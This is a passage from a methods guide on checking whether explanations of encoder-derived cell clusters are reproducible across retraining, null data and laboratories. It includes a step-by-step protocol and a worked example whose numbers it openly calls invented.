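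Removal cannot test the mean difference when the labels are fixed, because the result for the altered features is zero by construction. The mean difference is still a useful check on TGT. A gene is suspect if TGT changes it but its average hardly differs between the groups, and analysts can find such genes without retraining.

### A full protocol

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* notes that the best choice of perturbation and score isn't always clear. This leaves room to pick whichever combination looks best, so the analyst should settle as much as possible before seeing any results:

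1. State the claim. A claim about one encoder doesn't need most of these controls, while a claim about cell types needs nearly all of them.
2. Fix the rule for forming groups, the length of the explanations, the rule for matching groups, the stability measures and the pass marks.
3. Choose the number of retrainings from the lowest reappearance rate worth claiming. For example, 19 successes out of 20 support a rate of at least 0.78 at 95% confidence.
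4. Train the first encoder, form the groups and explain them. Run the explanation method twice on this encoder to measure its own variation.
5. Run the controls in the table of rivals, choosing λ and calibrating ε anew for every encoder.
6. Put the null data through the whole procedure, including the choice of λ.
7. Compare each real explanation with the most stable explanation in each null dataset.
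8. Report every explanation tested, and every group that had no match.

Step 7 uses the most stable null explanation because an analyst with many pairs of groups will tend to notice the most stable real ones. If *m* null datasets are available and *b* of them contain an explanation at least as stable as the real one, the p-value is

(b + 1) / (m + 1)

With 19 null datasets, the smallest possible value is 1/20, or 0.05. The comparison is strict, and some real differences will fail it.

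### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an analyst has 20,000 cells, 5,000 from each of four laboratories, with 2,000 genes per cell. An encoder and k-means produce 12 groups, which form 66 pairs, and the explanation for each pair lists ten genes. An explanation counts as returned if both groups have a match with an overlap of at least 0.5, at least seven of the ten genes recur with the same sign, and the old shift has a correctness of at least 0.8 in the new encoder. Two lists of ten genes chosen at random would share 0.05 genes on average.

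For the null comparison, the score is the average number of genes that recur over the first five retrainings, with zero for an unmatched pair. The analyst makes 19 permuted datasets and trains six encoders on each, one original and five retrainings. All the results below are invented:

| Control | Needed to pass | Groups 2 and 5 | Groups 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Returns in 18 of 20 | 19 | 20 |
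| Disjoint halves | Returns in both halves in 8 of 10 splits | 9 | 9 |
| Null data | Score above the best null score, 9.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Other designs | Returns in 2 of 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Single laboratories | Returns in 3 of 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Removed difference | Removed genes leave the list in 4 of 5 retrainings | 5 | 5 |

Groups 2 and 5 pass every test, although Group 5 merged with a neighbour in the twelfth retraining, the only failure with a new seed. None of the null datasets reached a score of 9.4, so the p-value is 0.05. These results are good evidence of a pattern across genes that doesn't depend on one seed, sample or laboratory. The analyst would still need the second kind of null data before calling the groups separate cell types.

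The explanation for Groups 7 and 8 is the more stable one under new seeds, but it fails the null comparison. In four of the 19 null datasets, the best explanation scored at least 8.6, which gives a p-value of 5/20, or 0.25. Those four explanations contain many of the same genes as the real one, all with unusually large variances. Such genes can stretch the map even when they vary independently, and k-means then splits the stretched part. Cells in Groups 7 and 8 may well differ in these genes, but the explanation's stability is not evidence that the groups are two kinds of cells.

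The analyst also plants a difference in three genes, and TGT recovers all three genes in four of five retrainings. This result is about the method as a whole, so it supports both explanations equally.

On average, 10 of the 12 groups have a match under a new seed, so the analyst also reports that only about 45 of the 66 pairs of groups could be compared.

### When retraining is expensive

The example needs 177 training runs: one original, 20 with new seeds, 20 on halves of the data, 114 on null data, three with other designs, four on single laboratories, ten with a difference removed and five with one planted. If a run on all the cells takes an hour, including its explanations, and the time is proportional to the number of cells, the total is 164 hours, of which 114 are for the null data.

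To shorten the test, it is better to cut seeds before null data, even though cutting the null data would save the most time, because more seeds add little once the explanation has reappeared in the first few. If the explanation also reappears when the representation is retrained on disjoint halves of the data, it is reasonable to drop the separate seed runs altogether.

An analyst who can run ten trainings could use one for the original encoder, two for a pair of disjoint halves, four for the halves of two null datasets, one for another design and two for single laboratories. The real and null scores would be comparable because both come from halves. Two null datasets can't produce a p-value below 1/3, so they can't confirm that an explanation is better than the null. But it would still be a clear warning if both contained explanations as stable as the real one.

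A model that needs less compute can also help to screen the data. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* finds that, for images on which unsupervised learning works well, its model with random patches can replace full training in a stability analysis. Such a substitute is likely to overstate stability across seeds, because it skips the training that makes the real encoder vary. Adding small random changes to a trained encoder's weights is a worse shortcut, because Kostrzewa and Zięba found that explanations that survive such changes can still fail under a new seed.

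Searching for explanations can take far longer than training the encoder, as it did for Reijnaers and colleagues with the housing data. In such cases, trying fewer values of λ would save more time than dropping a control, as long as the analyst tries the same values on the real and null data.
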